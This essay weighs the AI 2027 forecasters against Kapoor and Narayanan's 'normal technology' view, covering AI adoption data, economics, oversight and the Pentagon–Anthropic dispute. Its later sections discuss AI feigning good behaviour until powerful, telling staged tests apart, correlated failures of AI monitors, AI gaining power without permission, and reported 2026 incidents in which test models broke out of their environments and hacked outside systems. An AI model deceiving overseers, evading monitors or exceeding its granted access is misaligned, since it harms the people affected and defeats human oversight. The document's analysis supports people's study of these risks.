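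Effects on jobs are also hard to see. In the Census survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their headcount, as Tabarrok notes. Of the rest, slightly more had added staff than had cut it. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. The American economy did lose jobs in November 2026, according to Mutikani, but economists dismissed this as a blip. Hiring had also been slow while output grew quickly. AI could cause that combination, but so could many other things.

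Measured by AI companies' revenue, however, AI is spreading extremely fast. Alexander had suggested that what people will pay might be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. Fortune reported that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It also reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at an annual rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, though it had barely grown in two months.

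But the two companies' combined revenue is only about $120 billion a year, which would be less than half a percent of US economic output even if it all came from American customers. Most of it could come from a few industries that have adopted AI eagerly, especially software, while other firms hardly changed. Carollo and colleagues found that the companies making AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output, which is impressive growth but far from a transformation of the whole economy.

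### What would tell the two views apart

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about the labour market. Thompson had pointed out that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. These figures are consistent with a normal technology, as he argued, but also with AI 2027, which predicted little visible change before 2027. They are therefore evidence against people who predicted mass unemployment by now, but not against the forecasters.

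The number of people who have tried AI will not settle the dispute either, because both sides expect nearly everyone to use it eventually. Revenue could become useful evidence if it keeps growing. Another tenfold increase would bring the two companies' revenue to more than a trillion dollars a year. The critics would have difficulty explaining that much revenue, because customers would be unlikely to pay it unless AI were doing a large share of their work.

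A better measure would be the delay between when AI can do a task well and when most people who do that task rely on it. The critics think organizations, laws and habits cause most of this delay, so it should stay long even as AI improves. The forecasters think a sufficiently capable AI would do much of the work of adoption itself, so the delay should shrink with each generation. The St. Louis Fed's economists plan to keep updating their figures for each occupation and task. If the figure for medical secretaries rose from 17% to 60% within a year of a better model's release, that would be strong evidence for the forecasters, because privacy rules and the risk of serious mistakes are the kind of obstacles the critics expect to last.

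Another useful measure would be how often AI does a whole task without anyone checking the result. Time savings will probably stay small as long as people review everything, and the critics expect people to keep reviewing AI's work wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

The one-year estimate needs to be tested against the physical economy. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's first estimate. Kokotajlo's scenario requires factories to change faster in 2028 than they did during World War II. A change that fast would be obvious from the output of robots and machine tools long before economists finished revising the productivity figures.

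This test only works if superintelligence arrives, because Kokotajlo's estimate starts from the moment it exists. An uneventful 2028 without superintelligence would show that his dates were wrong, but little about how fast such an AI would spread. If the forecasters are right that a superhuman AI researcher will appear in 2027, the two years after that will be the first serious test of Narayanan's claim that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

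## Whether capable AI must be given power

Even if AI became capable enough to remake the economy within a year, people could refuse to let it own property, command weapons or run a company unsupervised. Kapoor and Narayanan base most of their confidence about safety on that refusal. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but for people to lose control, capable systems would first have to gain a great deal of power and then use it against human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan want to prevent the first step. They think the forecasters have little hope of preventing it and therefore concentrate on alignment, to make sure that a powerful AI doesn't act against human interests.

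In the Bankless debate, Narayanan objected that Kokotajlo seemed to treat giving AI power as inevitable once the capabilities exist. If people put AI in charge of factories and give it legal authority, Narayanan said, "we've already lost", even if no catastrophe follows, because a democracy should not make that choice. Kokotajlo did not defend the choice, and said that a civilization relying on the good values of an army of superintelligences would already have taken an enormous risk. But he predicted that people will make that choice, which Narayanan doubts.

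The critics use "power" in two senses. In their essay it means the ability to change one's environment, while in the debate Narayanan mostly meant permission, such as the authority to control money or act without supervision. Withholding permission usually limits ability, because an AI without access to a bank account cannot spend money. But an AI could also act without permission, by breaking into a network or persuading an employee to make an unauthorized payment, so the critics also need security that works against the AI itself.

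### Liability, insurance and regulation

Narayanan expects the limits to come mainly from the organizations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and law firms, and much less from the companies that build it. His example was Air Canada's chatbot for answering customers' questions, which could not book flights. When it gave a customer wrong information that cost them money, the customer sued and the airline had to make up the loss. Narayanan argued that if a company is liable for the mistakes of such a simple system, it will have to find better ways of supervising AI before it tries anything more ambitious. He included insurance among these, and mentioned a startup that already insures companies against chatbot errors.

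A company is more likely to keep supervising its AI when it gains little by stopping. Suppose an unsupervised AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, which is an expected loss of $500,000 a year. A firm would keep the supervision if dropping it saved $100,000 a year, but might well drop it to save $5 million. Narayanan expects the savings to be small in most fields, whereas Kokotajlo expects massive gains in many. Their political disagreement therefore stems partly from their different views of how far AI can surpass people.

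Whether capable AI must be given power also depends on how much work it takes to supervise it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that having a person approve every decision would waste most of the benefit of automation. The person would approve everything without looking, or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. They prefer methods that take less work, such as audits, monitoring that calls a person only when something unusual happens, and automatic shutdowns. They also think an AI system should have access only to what it needs for its task, and that people should be able to reverse what it does. They expect supervising AI in these ways to make up a growing share of human jobs.

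The critics want rules for each industry where companies can make others bear the costs of their accidents. Meatpackers, steamboat operators, mining companies and airlines once competed by neglecting safety. The critics say such races end when regulation makes companies bear these costs themselves. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race, because accidents with civilian AI mostly hurt the country that allows them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no similar race in nuclear power, where local fears about safety led to a backlash.

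The critics themselves offer social media as a counterexample. Investigators can usually find out why a plane crashed, but researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. The Air Canada case was easy because one customer lost a known amount after one wrong answer. If a model slightly distorted millions of decisions, people might not know whom to sue. The critics also admit that a very large company could do catastrophic damage before any penalty put it out of business. Their essay doesn't cover military AI, although the scenario depends on rapid adoption by three groups, one of which is the armed forces.

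Narayanan also said that Americans are more apprehensive than excited about AI, and that enough of them would resist an authoritarian partnership between technology companies and the government. He thought that almost nobody outside Silicon Valley wanted either the utopia or the catastrophe that technologists describe. The scenario depends on government action, such as creating special economic zones and subsidizing AI companies, so opponents would only have to block those steps, not win a ban. This is a good point about the scenario's events in 2028, but it applies less to 2027, when a company automates its own research without needing much from the government.

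### Lobbying and rivalry with China

Kokotajlo agreed that AI could in principle be capable without being given power, but he expects that in practice capable AI will be given power. A company that had automated its research would own something extraordinarily valuable. It could credibly tell the government that China was building the same thing and would soon use it throughout its economy and armed forces. Kokotajlo predicts that officials would then agree to cut regulations. He stressed that this is a prediction about politics and does not follow from the technology.

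Kokotajlo imagined Narayanan in 2028 writing newspaper articles against letting superintelligences run factories, while the president and other powerful people shouted him down. By then the AI companies would have close ties to the government, which would have helped them with security, and their AIs might be better lobbyists than any human. Kokotajlo said the position would be "basically hopeless" by about March 2028 in the scenario, and that he would probably retire and spend time with his family. He therefore argued that people should intervene before anyone builds superintelligence.

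He also accepted that a government could resist the lobbying, in which case transforming the economy would take more than a year. So the forecasters' economic timetable depends on a political prediction, which they have analyzed much less than AI research. This is a weak point, because AI 2027's predictions have so far been less accurate about the reactions of governments and the public than about technology.

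His advice to act early does not require much confidence in the prediction, though. Even a moderate chance of losing the political fight in 2028 would be reason enough to start it sooner. The critics worry that early action would itself do harm. Restricting who may build advanced AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also leave fewer people in control of the technology, and the critics are more concerned about people using AI to dominate other people. Narayanan said he would retire if national policy came to revolve around a race to AGI, even before superintelligence existed.

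### The alien colony

Kokotajlo asked his listeners to imagine a million aliens landing on Earth, each slightly better than the best humans at everything. They would found a very productive colony, probably with a strong army. If their population doubled every six months, he said, they would outnumber humanity in a few years.

Starting from a million, the colony would pass eight billion after 13 doublings, or six and a half years. It could match humanity's labour sooner if its members also thought fifty times as fast as people, like the AIs in the scenario. The colony would then do the work of 50 million people at the start, and of eight billion after a little over seven doublings, or less than four years. For AI, doubling the population means making enough chips to run twice as many copies.

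Narayanan replied that all of this growth is a choice. It requires people to build the chip factories and decide to let whole groups of AI systems work without supervision, whereas aliens might arrive uninvited and multiply on their own. He first said that people will not make this choice, then that they "don't have to", which is a much weaker claim. It is also unclear who would choose. Thousands of firms and several governments could each run somewhat more AI because their rivals were doing so, without anyone choosing the total.

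Kokotajlo saw a problem with his own analogy to aliens, since people would probably unite against them and hesitate to put them in charge of an army. But he recalled that similar handovers of power had happened all the time under colonialism. He added that AI companies would tell everyone, including themselves, that their systems were under control.

Narayanan thought it dangerous even to picture humans on one side and AI on the other, because this assumes that all AI systems would work together towards the same goal. He wants developers to design AI systems so that the best defence against a malfunctioning AI is another AI. How well this works depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. If each of two monitors misses one harmful action in ten, and their errors are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. The second monitor adds nothing if it is a copy of the first and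 misses the same actions. Checks by other AIs would therefore be weakest in a company like OpenBrain, which runs hundreds of thousands of copies of one model.

### Oversight without alignment

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so requires no scientific breakthrough and does not even seem "particularly hard". One of their reasons is that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

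That test would not catch an AI that deliberately behaved well until it had enough power. The critics regard such deception as an important engineering problem, but not a reason for despair. Developers can examine a system's internals, and better AI also helps people detect deception. The critics would also add defences outside the AI, such as making power grids and computer networks harder to attack, which would protect against human attackers too.

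In the AI Futures Project essay, Alexander agreed that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level. In the scenario's slowdown ending, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. He also granted that controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as the critics expect, but he argued that it will not.

He explained the difference with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password and some care with email will stop most attackers, but nothing will stop Mossad. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that people can trust some of their tools, such as spam filters, that attackers have limited resources to spend on any one victim, and that attackers cannot overturn the laws protecting the victim's property. These assumptions fail against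 a determined state.

Intelligence agencies cannot rely on those assumptions, so they also worry about loyalty. However good its computer security is, the CIA still has to consider whether its employees are Russian spies. Alexander sees alignment as the AI equivalent of loyalty, and he would rather avoid having a superintelligent enemy than try to defend against one.

The comparison is persuasive if AI becomes far more capable than its overseers, but it does not show that this will happen. It also fits alignment less neatly than Alexander suggests. Because loyalty is so hard to verify, intelligence agencies also limit what each employee can see, as the critics recommend for AI. Developers have an advantage over these agencies because they can copy a model and test the copies in thousands of staged situations, though that advantage would shrink if the model could tell which situations were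 staged.

In their joint Asterisk essay, the two sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that today's AIs should not have autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. The forecasters think it may make sense to hand over important decisions later, once someone has rigorously shown that an AI is safe. They consider alignment essential for strong AGI because they expect other controls to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman.

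Kokotajlo and Narayanan came closest to agreeing during their Bankless discussion, when Kokotajlo asked what would happen if very powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027. Narayanan said that he would then have been "massively wrong on the timelines", and that if research on control had not sped up as well, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said that another fifteen years or so would make him much more optimistic, because control and alignment research would both have time to mature. Much of their disagreement about oversight is therefore about how long people will have to prepare it. The critics' claim that control is not particularly hard assumes that AI will develop slowly, so it gives little reassurance if the forecasters' current dates are right.

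### A forecast that could fulfil itself

Narayanan also worried that AI 2027 could help cause the race it describes. American officials who expect China to reorganize its economy around AI may decide to reorganize their own first, as if the country were at war, and suspend civil liberties in the process. Chinese officials may reason the same way, so each side would be acting only because it expected the other to.

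Kokotajlo answered that this was his "number one concern" about the scenario, and that if he came to regret AI 2027 on his deathbed, this would probably be why. He had published it as a gamble because he thought the AI companies were already aiming for the future it describes and would use their money and lobbyists to raise the threat of China whether or not he did. He hoped the scenario would add little to the race and do more to alarm people into changing course, but he was not entirely confident.

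Nobody can check how the gamble turned out, because nobody can observe the same years without AI 2027. Kokotajlo sounded more doubtful about the framing on Lawfare in August 2026. Richard Ngo, another writer on AI, had argued that the group was inadvertently reinforcing a harmful story about a race with China. He thought it might be better to reject the premise, since a country that loses control of its AI has not won anything. Kokotajlo said that policymakers in Washington already believed in the race and that his group wanted to show them a way out, but he added that Ngo might be right.

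Kokotajlo also regretted that in *AI 2040*, the group's scenario for a deal between America and China, almost nothing important happens until the two countries reach agreement. He now thought America should start with serious rules at home, which would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. This brings him closer to Narayanan, who wants democracies to set limits without waiting for their rivals.

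A reassuring forecast could also do harm, because officials who believe that courts, insurers and voters will restrain AI have less reason to strengthen them. Narayanan partly guards against this by urging people to prepare now for a public backlash.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government clashed with an AI company over the limits on its models, but the two sides wanted the opposite of what Kokotajlo had predicted. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon asked in January for unrestricted use of Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the Pentagon considered these limits unnecessary because laws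 and military policies already covered such uses, and that OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The Yale Journal on Regulation describes how the Pentagon invoked a rarely used law to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to adversaries such as China. The Pentagon could have let the relationship end through ordinary procurement instead. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that a judge had ruled for the company. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington, with one judge dissenting, upheld a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

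Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote in November that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

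Kokotajlo had expected companies to ask for fewer restrictions and the government to give in, but here the company asked for more and the government punished it. That counts against his account of who would lobby, but the result so far resembles the one he feared, with national security overriding limits on military AI. The dispute is also evidence against Narayanan's expectation that the organizations using AI will be cautious, since the user wanted fewer limits than the developer.

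The critics can fairly answer that they never claimed to cover military AI. The Pentagon also did not give an AI any authority. "All lawful purposes" still limits use to what the law allows, and the military says that people make the final decisions when it uses AI in the Iran conflict. A government's ability to remove a developer's safeguards is more worrying for both sides. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, celebrating an earlier ruling in the case, wrote that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

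### Release rules and talks with China

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan called the designation a concerning example of government control over AI. They argued against letting officials decide which models companies may release. They reasoned that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a restriction would delay access to new capabilities by a few months at most, and enforcing it would require ever wider powers over research. They preferred to help hospitals, schools and power companies find their own security flaws, and to have suppliers screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully.

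At that time there were only rumours of an executive order on voluntary pre-release testing and of licences for AI companies. Even rumours of licensing point away from the deregulation Kokotajlo predicted, though he expected the real pressure to come only after a company had automated its research.

The same essay gives a reason to doubt the critics' optimism. Kapoor and Narayanan write that America is "not great at normal policymaking". They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both they and the forecasters support. A government that cannot pass measures both sides agree on may not resist pressure from companies warning about China.

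Diplomacy went somewhat better than in the race ending of AI 2027. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China would start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control". This is roughly what Narayanan had hoped for on Bankless, where he predicted growing competition but thought diplomacy could keep it from becoming an all-out arms race.

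The talks did not produce a way for each country to check that the other is keeping its word, which Kokotajlo considers essential. Without inspections, both governments can praise human control of AI and still race to develop it. His group's plan would put inspectors from several countries in every new data centre used for AI research and publish everything that happens there.

### Break-ins during security tests

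In July 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into outside organizations' systems. Their developers had not intended this. Meta later confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

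Nobody decided to give these systems power over other companies' computers. They were able to break in, and a mistake gave them the opportunity. This counts against the idea that AI gets power only when people grant it, at least when the capability is breaking into things. It also supports Kokotajlo's prediction on Bankless that good controls are possible but AI companies would not invest enough in them.

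The critics could reply that this was an ordinary error, and that the remedy is to give a test system no more access than it needs. They could add that the models were careless and showed no sign of plotting. Both points are fair, but the companies involved know more about AI than almost anyone. If they can make such a mistake, so can the hospitals and law firms that Narayanan's argument relies on.

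The incidents also led to some of the resistance Narayanan had hoped for. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo described a petition in which a thousand AI company employees said the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. After OpenAI's incident, he estimated the chance that America would simply race ahead at 20%, down from 30%, and the chance of a verified slowdown with China at 18%, up from 15%.

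By his own numbers, an unrestrained race is far from inevitable. But he assigns most of the remaining probability to other outcomes, including slowing down by only a few months to stay ahead of China, or sabotaging China's AI projects. A few months would give courts, insurers and regulators very little time to develop the oversight Narayanan expects from them.
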